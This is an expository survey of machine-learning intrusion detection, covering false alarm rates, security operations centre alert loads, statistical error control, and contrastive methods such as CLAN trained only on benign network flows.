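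People tend to overlook how rare an event is when they judge a test for it, which is called the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies this to a small network with 1,000,000 log records and two intrusions a day. Each intrusion affects ten records, so the fraction of records that involve an intrusion is $\pi = 0.00002$. With a false positive rate of 0.001% and perfect recall, two thirds of the alarms would be real. With 70% recall, 58% would be. Every anomaly detection result that Axelsson reviewed had a false positive rate at least ten times too high for this network.

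Benchmarks can hide the problem because they contain many attacks. About a fifth of the flows in CIC-IDS2017 are attacks, and in another public dataset, CICIoT2023, attack flows outnumber benign ones 42 to 1. Fu and colleagues tested their detector on equal numbers of benign and attack flows. On CIC-IDS2017 it caught 99.64% of attacks and flagged 0.34% of benign flows, for an F1 score of 99.65%. At the same rates, the million-flow network would have about 3,400 false alarms and 100 correct ones a day, and the F1 score would be 5.5%.

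### Alarm load in working security centres

Large organisations send their alarms to a security operations centre, where analysts decide which to investigate. These centres rarely share data, but the one at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois did. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, analyses 115 million of its network alerts from 2018 to 2022. The centre had nine staff and received between 24,000 and 134,000 of these alerts a day, although from 2020 software handled some of them automatically.

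Only 0.01% of the alerts were connected to a successful attack. At least 27% came from attacks that failed. Another 49% were what analysts call benign triggers, where a rule correctly matches its pattern but the activity has a legitimate reason. For example, a machine that has to run old software may trigger an alert about an outdated version of Java. These alerts came from predefined rules, so harmless events can hide attacks in rule-based systems as well as in anomaly detectors. The alerts also missed 4 of the 11 successful attacks in those years.

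More recent figures are mostly second-hand, and they disagree. *Cutting the Fuse* (2025) says a typical enterprise centre receives over 17,000 alerts a week, more than half of them false. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) gives a median of about 100 alerts a day and nearly 1,000 for the largest organisations, but also cites reports of well over 10,000. Some of the disagreement probably depends on whether people count alerts before or after automatic filtering. By the lower estimates, a detector that raises 5,000 false alarms a day would produce about five times as many alerts as the largest organisations now receive from all their tools.

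Analysts who see few real attacks may also become worse at recognising them. Axelsson expected operators to lose faith in a system if half its alarms were false, but based this on studies of power stations and paper mills because nobody had tested it with intrusion alarms. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) describes a later test in which Dutt and colleagues trained one group on simulated alarms of which 52% were real, and another on alarms of which 12% were real. Both groups then judged a new set in which 32% were real. The group trained on more real attacks caught more attacks in the new set and mistook fewer false alarms for real ones. If this carries over to working analysts, a security team with thousands of false alarms will fail to act on some of the 95 attacks its detector flags.

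### Where the false alarms come from

Several different problems raise the false positive rate, and collecting more benign data solves only some of them.

The simplest is benign behaviour that happens to be absent from the training data. Suppose a harmless program accounts for one flow in 200,000, and the training data contain 200,000 flows, as Liuliakov and colleagues' did. If flows arrive independently, the chance that none of them comes from this program is

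$$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{200{,}000}\right)^{200{,}000} \approx 0.37.$$

With 1,000 such programs, which together make up only 0.5% of the traffic, about 368 would be missing from the training data. Each sends five flows a day in the million-flow network, so a detector that flags unfamiliar programs would raise about 1,840 false alarms a day. Ten times as much training data would probably include all 1,000 programs, so more benign data solves this problem as long as the set of programs stays the same.

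Benign traffic usually drifts away from the training data as people install new software and change how they work. Recent data can help a detector keep up with this drift, unlike more data from the original training period. Fu and colleagues trained their detector on Tuesday's benign traffic and tested it on later days. When they updated only the detector's rules, its precision (the share of alarms that are correct) was 19.48 percentage points lower than when they also updated the underlying network.

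Traffic is also bursty. Even bandwidth, connection lengths and the mix of applications vary widely, according to Stanford lecture slides on Sommer and Paxson's critique. A longer recording gives a better idea of how large the bursts get, which helps in setting a threshold, but the remaining false alarms may still arrive together. An average false positive rate of 0.5% over 30 days could mean no false alarms for 29 days and 150,000 on the thirtieth. *Predicting Tail-Risk Escalation in IDS Alert Time Series* (2026) argues that such surges do more damage than the typical alert rate because they overwhelm both analysts and automated systems.

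Attacks hidden in the training data mainly cause the detector to miss attacks, since it learns to accept them. They lead to false alarms indirectly, if a developer lowers the threshold to recover the lost recall. Collecting more data the same way won't help, because it will contain the same proportion of attacks. An intruder may also add attacks to the training data deliberately, so that the detector gradually learns to accept hostile activity.

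The threshold is also hard to set using only benign data. A developer who holds back enough of that data from training can measure the false positive rate at any threshold. If none of $n$ independent benign flows raises an alarm, the true rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence, so confirming a rate below 0.001% takes around 300,000 flows. But without attack examples, the developer can't measure how many attacks the threshold misses, or tell whether a stricter one would lose 1% of the recall or most of it.

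Finally, unusual activity may be harmless. The Stanford slides give the example of a user whose login fails 10,000 times. An attacker could be guessing passwords, or the user may have changed the password and forgotten to update a script that logs in automatically. Adding the script's failed logins to the training data would remove the false alarm, but if password guessing produces the same features, the detector would then miss that attack. A different kind of information would help, such as a record that the user changed the password that morning.

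### Sommer and Paxson's argument

Sommer and Paxson mainly argue that machine learning is better at finding things similar to its training examples than at finding things unlike them, so it should suit variants of known attacks better than novel ones. Recommending products in an online shop is a typical successful use, because the task is to find products that resemble what people have bought together before.

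A classifier only needs enough examples of two classes to tell them apart, but an outlier detector has examples of only one, so it needs what the Stanford slides call a "perfect model of normal". Mistakes also do more harm in intrusion detection than in many other uses of machine learning. A shopper can ignore a poor recommendation, but an analyst has to spend time investigating a false alarm, and a missed attack can do serious damage. When an alarm shows only that a computer's web traffic did not match its profile, the analyst still has to find out why.

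Sommer and Paxson also considered such detectors hard to evaluate, partly because realistic public data are scarce. An early evaluation for DARPA, the US defence research agency, shows the difficulty. Signature-based systems caught far fewer attacks when the attacks were new to them, but their false positive rates did not rise in the same way. Axelsson suspected this was because the testers had varied the attacks but not the background traffic. Such a test does not measure how a detector copes with new benign behaviour.

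Fu and colleagues' detector outperformed two classifiers early in the week, but the classifiers caught up by the end, when they had seen every kind of attack in the test. Although the early lead looks like a counterexample to the main claim, the later result fits Sommer and Paxson's view that machine learning works well on familiar attacks.

Their argument is weaker where they call for a perfect model of normal traffic. In the million-flow network, a false positive rate of about 0.01% would be enough to make half the alarms real. A detector could reach that rate, but it is a demanding standard. Fu and colleagues' detector had rates of 0.10% to 0.50% on three datasets, 10 to 50 times higher.

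Sommer and Paxson wanted researchers to keep using machine learning. They advised first deciding which attacks matter in which environment and how much harm a missed attack would do, then keeping the detector's task narrow, reducing the harm from its errors and working out why it succeeds or fails. Later systems follow much of this advice.

### Narrower models of normal traffic

A narrow task makes normal behaviour easier to describe. One detector in the Stanford slides examines only the values that visitors send to programs on a web server. It measures the length of each value and which characters it contains. Attacks should stand out on these features because overflowing a program's memory takes a long input, and climbing through a server's folders takes many dots and slashes.

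Fu and colleagues' system, IDSForge, narrows the task by keeping a separate set of rules for each server. Traffic to one server depends on the services it offers, so it varies less than the traffic of a whole network. For every benign training flow, an autoencoder outputs a lower bound $l_j$ and an upper bound $u_j$ for each of eight features, which together form a box around the flow. Two of the terms in the training loss pull in opposite directions:

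$$-\sum_j \ln(u_j-l_j) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\text{volume of the box}}{\text{number of benign flows inside it}}.$$

The left term grows as the intervals shrink, so it favours wide boxes that can include benign flows absent from the training data. The right term favours tight boxes around dense groups of flows, which attacks are less likely to fall inside. Removing the right term lowered the F1 score by 27.51 percentage points, and removing the left term lowered it by 1.16.

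The boxes become rules that Suricata, a widely used open-source detection program, can run directly. When a flow lies outside every box for its server, the system reports the nearest box and the limits that the flow violated. This gives the analyst a starting point, though they can't tell from an unusual packet length alone whether anyone meant harm. In tests on replayed traffic, the rules' F1 scores in Suricata were 0.69 to 2.11 points lower than offline, mostly because Suricata computes the features while a flow is still in progress.

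Many local boxes seem to work better than one global boundary. When Fu and colleagues used the same autoencoder with a single threshold on its reconstruction error, recall fell by 21.75 points. In their ablation study, they did not test the separation by server on its own, so it is unclear how much that choice contributes.

### Aggregation and triage

Sommer and Paxson also recommended measuring traffic over longer intervals, since averages are more stable than single flows. The price is that short attacks become harder to see. Suppose anomaly scores vary independently with standard deviation $\sigma$, and an attack raises the scores of $m$ flows in a window of $n$ by $\delta$ each. The average rises by $m\delta/n$, while its standard deviation is $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. The ratio of signal to noise is therefore

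$$\frac{m\,\delta}{\sigma\sqrt{n}}.$$

Averaging over a window of 100 flows makes this ratio ten times larger than for a single flow if a flood fills the window, but ten times smaller if the attack consists of one flow. Bursts reduce the benefit of averaging further, because neighbouring flows then rise and fall together, so their variations don't cancel out.

Grouping alarms after detection avoids this loss. In November 2021, an intruder broke into a database server at the Illinois centre that Yang and colleagues studied. The break-in set off about 1,100 alerts, 1,069 of them for login attempts from the compromised server to other machines. An analyst needs to see only one of these login alerts. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a study of detection rules in security centres, found that rules caused significantly more work when they didn't limit repeated alerts or didn't distinguish successful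 attacks from failed ones.

Another option is a second stage that investigates each alert. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) used language-model agents that could search a network's logs. One agent proposed a decision, another challenged it and a third judged between them. Dismissing an alert required stronger evidence than passing it on to analysts. The test used 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from attacks. Five simpler ways of using the same model each missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts. The new system missed 3.1% and passed 18.4% of all alerts to analysts.

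These figures imply that only about a dozen of the 1,022 benign alerts reached an analyst. If the agents did as well on the 5,000 false alarms in the middle row of the table, about 60 would remain, alongside 92 real attacks. That would make an unusable detector practical, but the assumption is optimistic. Three rules produced 981 of the benign alerts in the test, and 433 of those were ordinary successful logins to a mail server. An anomaly detector's false alarms are unusual events by definition, so innocent explanations for them should be harder to find.

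### Learning from operators' decisions

When analysts dismiss an alarm, they identify benign flows that the detector failed to recognise. Fu and colleagues use these flows to keep up with drift. Their system stores the false positives that operators confirm for each server and starts an update when the false positive rate on operator-verified traffic exceeds 1%. It then generates 64 artificial benign flows from each existing box and trains the autoencoder on them together with the stored false positives. The artificial flows replace the original training traffic, so the organisation doesn't have to keep it. Finally, the system adds the new boxes to the old ones.

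If the 1% trigger applied to all benign traffic, the million-flow network could have almost 10,000 false alarms a day without starting an update. Fu and colleagues didn't use the trigger in their day-by-day experiment. They updated the detector each evening with that day's benign flows. The experiment shows the value of fresh benign data, but not whether operators could supply enough of it by sorting through alarms.

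Fu and colleagues proved that updating the rules from feedback never makes the detector reject a flow it previously accepted. If an operator mistakes an attack for a false alarm, the detector will therefore keep accepting similar attacks until someone removes the rule. It will also keep accepting benign behaviour that has since died out, which an intruder could imitate. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) describes a similar process in hand-written rules, where exceptions added to silence false positives persist and accumulate.

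A more cautious design keeps the detector unchanged and trains a separate system to decide which alarms to close. *CORTEX* (2025) cites one such system, AACT, which closes benign alerts and escalates critical ones by imitating analysts' past decisions. Mistakes then affect how alarms are handled, but analysts can still review the original alarms.

### Controlling the error rate statistically

P-values are a more formal way to limit false alarms. An input's p-value is the probability that a normal input would look at least as unusual. A detector that flags only inputs with p-values of at most 0.05 should have a false positive rate of at most 5%.

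However, this reasoning fails for inputs that a detector has already flagged. Suppose the threshold is at the 95th percentile of normal scores, and the statistical test uses the same score. A normal input at the 98th percentile has a p-value of 0.02, which seems significant. Every other normal input above the threshold also has a p-value below 0.05, so the test confirms every false alarm. The right comparison is with other flagged normal inputs. These make up 5% of all normal inputs, and 2% of all normal inputs score at least as high as this one, so the corrected p-value is $0.02/0.05 = 0.40$.

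Cao, Dang and Vo (2026), in *Post-Anomaly Detection Inference for Deep SVDD*, developed such a correction for Deep SVDD. Their method, PADI, treats each input as an underlying signal plus Gaussian noise. When the detector flags an input, PADI compares it with a separate set of normal inputs. The null hypothesis is that they all share the same signal:

$$H_0:\; s^{\text{test}} = s^{\text{ref}}.$$

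The test measures how far the flagged input $x$ is from the average reference input $\bar x^{\text{ref}}$, adding up the absolute differences over all features:

$$T = \sum_j |x_j-\bar x_j^{\text{ref}}|.$$

To find how large $T$ tends to be among flagged inputs, PADI varies the data along a single line and holds everything else fixed. The encoder is piecewise linear, so the squared distance from the centre is quadratic on each piece of the line. Solving these quadratics gives the intervals where the detector would still raise an alarm. The p-value is the probability of a value at least as large as the observed $T$, under a Gaussian distribution restricted to those intervals and to the part of the line where no difference $x_j-\bar x_j^{\text{ref}}$ changes sign.

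Cao and colleagues set the detector's threshold at the 95th percentile of normal training scores and the significance level at 0.05. PADI's false positive rate stayed close to 5% on artificial data, on five tabular datasets, and on patches of photographs from five categories of manufactured goods and materials, while the uncorrected test had far higher rates. PADI also detected more anomalies than a simpler valid correction on all the real datasets. None of the datasets contained network traffic.

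The 5% applies to normal inputs that the detector has already flagged. If the detector flags 5% of benign flows and PADI confirms 5% of those, the combined false positive rate is 0.25%. That is still 2,500 false alarms a day in the million-flow network. A combined rate of 0.001% would require a significance level of 0.0002, and a test that strict would also dismiss more real attacks.

The guarantee depends on the Gaussian model and on all normal inputs sharing one signal. Benign network traffic is a mixture of web browsing, backups, video calls and much else, so no single average describes it well. A flow from a newly installed backup program has a different signal from the reference flows. PADI would correctly reject the null hypothesis, but the analyst would still receive a false alarm.

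## CLAN and its forerunners: contrastive training on benign data alone

A single centroid can represent traffic as varied as web browsing, backups and video calls only if the encoder maps all of it close together. Deep SVDD trains the encoder only to pull embeddings toward the centroid, so the encoder can discard a feature that would have exposed an attack. Contrastive training pulls the embeddings of positive pairs together but also pushes those of negative pairs apart. A developer who has only benign data must then decide what to use as negative pairs.

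### The InfoNCE loss

Contrastive methods usually make their own pairs from unlabelled data, so researchers call them self-supervised. The most common loss is InfoNCE, which van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018) introduced in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*. In one of their experiments, a network summarised a stretch of speech and then had to distinguish the next sound from random alternatives.

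In *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) applied a loss of the same form to photographs. Their method, SimCLR, makes two altered copies of each photograph by randomly cropping it, distorting its colours and blurring it. The two copies form a positive pair, and the copies of the other photographs in the batch are the negatives. In a batch of 4,096 photographs, each positive pair has 8,190 negatives.

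Let $u$ be the embedding of one copy, $v_0$ that of its partner, and $v_1,\dots,v_K$ those of the negatives, all scaled to length 1. *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) gives the loss in its current standard form, which for one input is

$$L_{\text{InfoNCE}} = -\ln \frac{\exp(u\cdot v_0/\tau)}{\sum_{i=0}^{K}\exp(u\cdot v_i/\tau)}.$$

The fraction is the probability of choosing the right partner in a multiple-choice question with $K+1$ options. Suppose the partner has a cosine similarity of 0.9 to the input, and two negatives have similarities of 0.1 and −0.2. With the temperature $\tau$ at 0.5, the three exponentials are 6.05, 1.22 and 0.67, so the fraction is 0.76 and the loss is 0.27. At $\tau=0.1$ the loss is 0.0004. A lower temperature makes the loss depend mostly on the negatives closest to the input.

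The choice of alterations determines what the encoder learns to ignore. Chen and colleagues suspected that a network trained with cropping alone could match two crops of a photograph by their colours, without learning what the photograph shows. Distorting the colours removes that shortcut.

### The conflict with one-class detection

Repulsion prevents the collapse that threatens Deep SVDD. If an encoder maps every input to the same point, each input is as similar to its negatives as to its partner, and with 255 negatives the loss is $\ln 256 = 5.55$. If partners coincide but all negatives lie at right angles to the input, the loss at $\tau=0.5$ falls to 3.57. By the same calculation, however, InfoNCE penalises the tight cluster of normal embeddings that a distance-based detector needs.

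Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, proved what happens as the number of negatives grows. With $u^-$ for the embedding of a random negative, the loss minus $\ln K$ approaches

$$-\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}[u\cdot v_0] \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{u}\Big[\ln \mathbb{E}_{u^-}\big[\exp(u\cdot u^-/\tau)\big]\Big].$$

The first term is smallest when partners have the same embedding. The second is smallest when the embeddings spread evenly over the sphere, if some encoder can achieve this. An even spread is useful for images of cats, ships and aeroplanes because it preserves the differences between them.

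Sohn, Li and colleagues (2020) explained in *Learning and Evaluating Representations for Deep One-Class Classification* why this is a problem when all the training data belong to one class. Every negative is another normal input, so the loss pushes normal inputs away from each other. Researchers call this class collision. If normal embeddings cover the whole sphere, any anomaly will land close to some of them. The centroid also becomes useless, because evenly spread unit vectors average to zero.

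Their experiments on CIFAR-10, with one class of photograph as normal, support the argument. SimCLR-style training applies the loss to the output of a small extra network, the projection head, which developers usually discard after training. As the batches grew, the projection head's embeddings became nearly uniform, and anomaly detection using them was only slightly better than chance. Across models with different batch sizes and training schemes, AUROC had a correlation of 0.914 with the logarithm of a measure of distance from uniformity.

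The encoder's output, just before the projection head, did far better, with an AUROC of 0.890. The loss acts on it only indirectly. Smaller batches also helped, because fewer negatives mean less pressure towards uniformity, but batches of fewer than 16 made it harder to learn useful embeddings. A batch of 32 worked best, whereas ordinary image classification benefits from batches of thousands.

### Rotated copies as separate distributions

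Sohn and colleagues' main remedy is distribution augmentation, which rotates every training photograph by 90, 180 and 270 degrees and treats each result as a new photograph. Two crops of an upright dog still form a positive pair, but the upright dog and the same dog on its side form a negative pair. Since all four orientations must share the sphere, the upright photographs can occupy a smaller part of it.

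After training, they discard the projection head and fit a simple detector to the embeddings. The table gives AUROCs with a one-class SVM as the detector. The last column is for an encoder trained to predict how far each photograph had been rotated, without a contrastive loss.

| Dataset | Ordinary contrastive | With rotated copies | Rotation prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.890 | 0.925 | 0.908 |
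| CIFAR-100 | 0.824 | 0.865 | 0.828 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.939 | 0.948 | 0.946 |
| Cats and dogs | 0.877 | 0.896 | 0.837 |
| Faces, with glasses as the anomaly | 0.835 | 0.845 | 0.658 |
| Mean, weighted by number of classes | 0.869 | 0.899 | 0.871 |

The improvement is consistent, though on faces it is smaller than the variation between runs. On photographs of manufacturing defects, using rotated copies raised the AUROC from 0.802 to 0.865, about the same as the 0.863 for rotation prediction. The embeddings also seem to have become compact, since a single Gaussian fitted to them scored 0.920 on CIFAR-10, almost as high as the more flexible detectors.

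*CSI* (Tack, Mo and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar method developed at the same time. Salehi and colleagues explain that it treats each shifted copy as an anomaly relative to its original, and that an additional loss trains the network to recognise which shift produced the copy. They also note that contrastive training lengthens the embeddings of normal images before scaling. A score that uses only direction ignores this length.

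Sohn and colleagues doubted that the altered copies have to look abnormal. Using mirror images as the extra distribution raised the AUROC on CIFAR-10 to 0.907, even though mirrored photographs look normal. In another test, they randomly rotated the normal photographs, so rotated images were no longer unusual. Rotation prediction fell to 0.607, while the contrastive method still scored 0.924. Distribution augmentation therefore works even when the altered copies are normal, which is a weaker requirement than CLAN places on its altered flows.

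### From positive copies to negative copies

Several researchers had already applied ordinary contrastive training to network flows. Their systems differ mainly in how they make positive pairs. SSCL-IDS replaces some of a flow's features with those of another flow. CLDNN masks some features. ConFlow passes the same flow through the neural network twice, switching off a different random set of units each time. All three use a loss like InfoNCE, with other flows as negatives.

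For network traffic, it is hard to know which alterations are harmless. Suppose a positive pair consists of a flow and a copy that omits the amount of outgoing data. A low loss requires the two embeddings to be close, so the encoder learns to depend less on that feature. In the earlier two-feature example, the amount of outgoing data was the only feature that distinguished data theft from benign traffic.

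Wilkie, Hindy and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Self-Supervised Network Intrusion Detection using Augmented Negative Pairs*, swapped the positive and negative pairs. Their method, CLAN, treats any two benign flows as a positive pair, and a benign flow and a randomly altered flow as a negative pair. This removes the class collision, because the loss no longer pushes benign flows apart.

They derive the loss from a model in which every class of traffic forms one cluster:

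1. Assume that the embeddings of class $c$ follow a Gaussian with mean $\mu_c$ and the same variance $\sigma^2$ as every other class. Class 0 is benign. If all classes are equally common, Bayes' theorem gives

$$P(y=0\mid x)=\frac{\exp(-\|z-\mu_0\|^2/2\sigma^2)}{\sum_c \exp(-\|z-\mu_c\|^2/2\sigma^2)}.$$

2. Maximise this probability for the benign training flows. The negative logarithm of the fraction has two terms. The first pulls $z$ towards the benign mean, and the second pushes it away from the attack means. Wilkie and colleagues replace the second term, in effect, with minus the sum of the distances to those means.

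3. Replace the distance to each mean with the average distance to samples from that class, so that nobody has to recompute the means during training. For a Gaussian in $k$ dimensions,

$$\mathbb{E}\|z-z'\|^2=\|z-\mu_c\|^2+k\sigma^2,$$

   so the two differ only by a constant.

4. Use altered benign flows in place of the missing attacks. The function $\psi$ changes each feature with probability $p$, replacing it with a random number drawn uniformly between $-b$ and $b$. The derivation assumes that the results represent every class of traffic equally.

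5. Add a margin $m$, beyond which an altered flow no longer affects the loss.

The second step approximates the exact term, which depends mainly on the nearest attack mean, with a simple sum that counts all the means equally. This sum rewards pushing distant clusters away without limit, but the margin removes that incentive. The fourth step has no such safeguard, and random changes to benign flows may not produce anything like the real mix of attacks. The derivation therefore motivates the loss, but experiments are needed to show whether it works.

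For a batch of $B$ benign flows with embeddings $z_a$, and altered flows with embeddings $\tilde z_n=\phi(\psi(x_n))$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{CLAN}}=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{a=1}^{B}\Big[\sum_{j\ne a} d(z_a,z_j)+\sum_{n=1}^{B}\max\big(0,\;m-d(z_a,\tilde z_n)\big)\Big].$$

Wilkie and colleagues found that cosine distance worked better than squared Euclidean distance. On the unit sphere, cosine distance corresponds to a von Mises–Fisher distribution, a bell-shaped cluster around one direction.

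Suppose two benign flows have embeddings $(1,0)$ and $(0.96,0.28)$. Their cosine distance, on the scale from 0 to 1, is 0.02, and the pair adds this amount to the first sum. An altered flow at $(0.6,0.8)$ lies 0.2 from the first benign flow, so with $m=0.5$ it adds a penalty of 0.3. An altered flow at $(-0.6,0.8)$ lies 0.8 away and adds nothing.

Like Deep SVDD's loss, this one favours a tight benign cluster, but an encoder that maps everything to one point has a loss of $Bm$, not zero. To reach zero, an encoder must place all benign flows at one point and all altered flows at least $m$ away. It can therefore discard only information it doesn't need to distinguish benign flows from altered ones.

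### A score with a fixed cost

Once training ends, CLAN computes the centroid $\mu_0$ of the benign training embeddings and stores it. It then estimates the probability that a new flow is benign as

$$P(y=0\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,e^{-d(\phi(x),\,\mu_0)}$$

and raises an alarm unless this exceeds 0.5. The developer chooses the constant $Z$, so the number isn't a calibrated probability. The rule is equivalent to accepting a flow when its distance is below $\ln(2/Z)$. Setting $Z=1.34$, for example, gives a distance threshold of 0.40.

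CLAN needs one pass through the encoder and one distance calculation for each new flow, regardless of the size of the training set. The earlier contrastive detectors give each training flow its own small region of the sphere, so they have to search for the training flow nearest to each new one. With 500,000 benign training flows and a million new flows a day, a simple search needs 500 billion distance calculations a day, compared with CLAN's one million. Approximate search methods could reduce the difference, but the earlier detectors would still have to store the training embeddings.

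### Altered flows as a reference distribution

Learning from artificial anomalies has a firmer theoretical basis than CLAN's derivation suggests. *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection* (Steinwart, Hush and Scovel, 2005) showed that anomaly detection is equivalent to classifying normal data against samples from a known reference distribution.

Let $q(x)$ be the density of benign flows and $r(x)$ that of the reference. Give benign samples a total weight of $s$ and reference samples a weight of $1-s$. The probability that a sample at $x$ is benign is

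$$\frac{s\,q(x)}{s\,q(x)+(1-s)\,r(x)},$$

which exceeds one half exactly when

$$\frac{q(x)}{r(x)}>\frac{1-s}{s}.$$

With equal weights, the best classifier accepts the region where benign flows are denser than the artificial reference samples. Steinwart and colleagues proved that a sequence of classifiers approaches the lowest possible error if and only if the regions they accept approach this one. The reference samples serve as a baseline for measuring how concentrated the benign data are, so they do not have to imitate attacks.

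In a related result, van den Oord and colleagues showed that InfoNCE's best possible similarity score is proportional to the density of the positives divided by the density of the negatives. In ordinary contrastive training on benign data, both densities describe benign flows, whereas in CLAN the denominator is the density of altered flows.

Wilkie and colleagues do not connect CLAN to this result, but a simple case of their loss leads to a similar rule. Take $m=1$, so that the cosine distance never exceeds the margin, and let $g$ and $a$ be the mean embeddings of benign and altered flows. In large batches, minimising the loss amounts to minimising

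$$g\cdot a-\|g\|^2.$$

Only the part of each embedding that lies along $g$ matters. An encoder with unlimited flexibility therefore does best by mapping every input to one of two opposite points on the sphere. Let $g$ and $a$ now stand for the two means measured along that axis. Moving a small group of inputs to the benign point lowers the loss when

$$\frac{q(x)}{r(x)}>\frac{g}{2g-a}.$$

If benign and altered flows hardly overlap, $g$ is close to 1 and $a$ is close to −1, so the threshold is about one third. The ideal encoder then accepts a flow wherever benign traffic is at least about a third as dense as altered traffic. Real encoders are smoother and give graded scores, but the calculation shows how strongly the altered flows shape the boundary.

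In the earlier two-feature example, with both features measured in standard deviations from the benign mean, the data theft has an outgoing amount of 4 and the new video-call program has a packet length of 5. Resampling with $b=5$ produces altered flows similar to each, so CLAN learns to separate both from the benign training traffic. It should catch the theft, which Deep SVDD missed, but still raise a false alarm on the video call. With $b=3$, no altered flow is as extreme as either, so their scores depend on how the network extrapolates.

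Random resampling cannot distinguish attacks from unrecorded benign behaviour. CLAN therefore builds the closed-world assumption into its training by treating the unoccupied space around the recorded benign flows as malicious.

### Detection results

Wilkie and colleagues tested CLAN on Lycos2017, a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, with 13 classes of attack. All the detectors in the comparison were trained on benign flows alone. DUAD builds on autoencoders. SimSiam pulls altered copies of the same input together without negative examples and relies on the design of its network to avoid collapse.

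| Attack class | CLAN | DUAD | SimSiam | CLDNN | Deep SVDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet | 0.916 | 0.819 | 0.996 | 0.952 | 0.751 |
| Distributed flood (DDoS) | 0.997 | 0.979 | 0.999 | 0.989 | 0.997 |
| GoldenEye flood | 0.932 | 0.951 | 0.900 | 0.980 | 0.893 |
| Hulk flood | 0.978 | 0.968 | 0.998 | 0.979 | 0.993 |
| Slow HTTP Test | 0.992 | 0.955 | 0.542 | 0.613 | 0.976 |
| Slowloris | 0.993 | 0.930 | 0.983 | 0.874 | 0.971 |
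| FTP password guessing | 0.944 | 0.962 | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.968 |
| Port scan | 0.989 | 0.983 | 0.990 | 0.850 | 0.949 |
| SSH password guessing | 0.956 | 0.889 | 0.864 | 0.958 | 0.963 |
| Web password guessing | 0.908 | 0.865 | 0.786 | 0.785 | 0.673 |
| Cross-site scripting | 0.963 | 0.943 | 0.766 | 0.849 | 0.659 |
| Heartbleed | 0.998 | 0.979 | 0.999 | 0.943 | 0.999 |
| SQL injection | 0.897 | 0.831 | 0.963 | 0.949 | 0.745 |
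| **Mean AUROC** | **0.959** | **0.927** | **0.907** | **0.901** | **0.887** |

SSCL-IDS and ConFlow averaged 0.884 and 0.882. The lead over SimSiam, the best self-supervised rival, is 0.052. Deep SVDD scored 0.887, much higher than its 0.736 on known attacks in the later CLAD paper, so baseline scores evidently depend a good deal on the experimental set-up.

CLAN's strength is its consistency across classes. Its AUROC never fell below 0.897, while SimSiam's fell to 0.542 on its worst class. Of the eight self-supervised models, CLAN had the highest AUROC on only three classes (Slow HTTP Test, web password guessing and cross-site scripting) and the lowest on botnets, FTP password guessing and SQL injection. Without the three classes where it scored highest, CLAN's mean AUROC is 0.960, compared with 0.969 for SimSiam.

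Much of the difference comes from Slow HTTP Test, an attack that ties up a web server by sending requests very slowly. The seven other self-supervised methods scored between 0.509 and 0.634 on it, while the eight conventional anomaly detectors scored about 0.90 or more. Perhaps training on altered positive pairs made the seven methods insensitive to the features that distinguish the attack from benign traffic. The comparison can't establish this, because CLAN also differs from them in how it scores flows. Pairing CLAN's encoder with a nearest-neighbour score, or SimSiam's with a centroid score, would separate the two explanations.

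CLAN outperformed DUAD, the best conventional detector, on 11 of the 13 classes. It also beat all eight conventional detectors on botnets, but every competing self-supervised method did better.

Wilkie and colleagues present CLAN as a way to reduce the high false positive rates of anomaly detectors, but they report AUROCs without false positive rates. Applied to CLAN's mean AUROC, the bound from the BETH example shows only that its average FPR@95 is below 83%, though the true figure may be far lower.

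### Fine-tuning with a few labels

Pre-training on benign flows can also be the first step in building an ordinary classifier. Wilkie and colleagues added an output layer to each self-supervised model and trained it further on a small labelled sample that included attacks. The table shows macro F1, the mean of the per-class F1 scores, averaged over ten random samples of training data.

| Labelled flows per class | CLAN | Best rival |
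|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.496 | 0.483 (SimSiam) |
| 16 | 0.538 | 0.521 (BYOL) |
| 64 | 0.589 | 0.583 (BYOL) |
| 256 | 0.655 | 0.658 (BYOL) |
| 1,024 | 0.739 | 0.735 (ConFlow) |

BYOL, like SimSiam, trains without negatives. CLAN came first at seven of the eight sample sizes tested, but its lead never exceeded 0.017 and was below 0.007 from 32 flows per class onward. The number of labeled flows mattered much more than the choice of pre-training, since going from 8 to 1,024 per class raised CLAN's score by 0.243.

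### When real attacks do not resemble the altered flows

An altered flow can be easy to recognise for reasons unrelated to attacks. For example, a flow of 14 packets with an average length of 512 bytes has 7,168 bytes in total. If resampling changes the average length to 900 bytes and leaves the other features alone, the total no longer equals the packet count times the average length. An encoder could learn to detect such inconsistencies, which never appear in real attacks because software computes all the features from the same packets.

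In *Learning to Detect Cyber Attacks*, Zhou, Lau and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to separate benign connections from an equal number of random points, drawn uniformly over the possible feature values. The data came from NSL-KDD, an older intrusion benchmark. With more training data, the network got better at separating benign connections from random points, as the theory predicts, but became less accurate on two of the four types of real attack.

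Their explanation is that the network may have learned what makes data realistic. Real attacks are realistic too, so many ended up on the benign side of the boundary. Moving the threshold to allow 5% false positives on held-out benign data solved much of the problem, and accuracy then improved with more data for all four types. The scores evidently contained some information about attacks despite the misplaced original threshold.

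The results were uneven on other performance measures. Zhou and colleagues used the area under the precision–recall curve. On this measure, random guessing gets a score equal to the share of attacks in the test data. On NSL-KDD, their network scored 0.937 for probing attacks, against 0.848 for Deep SVDD, but only 0.389 for remote access attacks, where Deep SVDD scored 0.515. On a second dataset, their network scored 0.582 for fuzzing, an attack that sends malformed inputs. Deep SVDD scored 0.246, below the 0.348 that random guessing would have scored.

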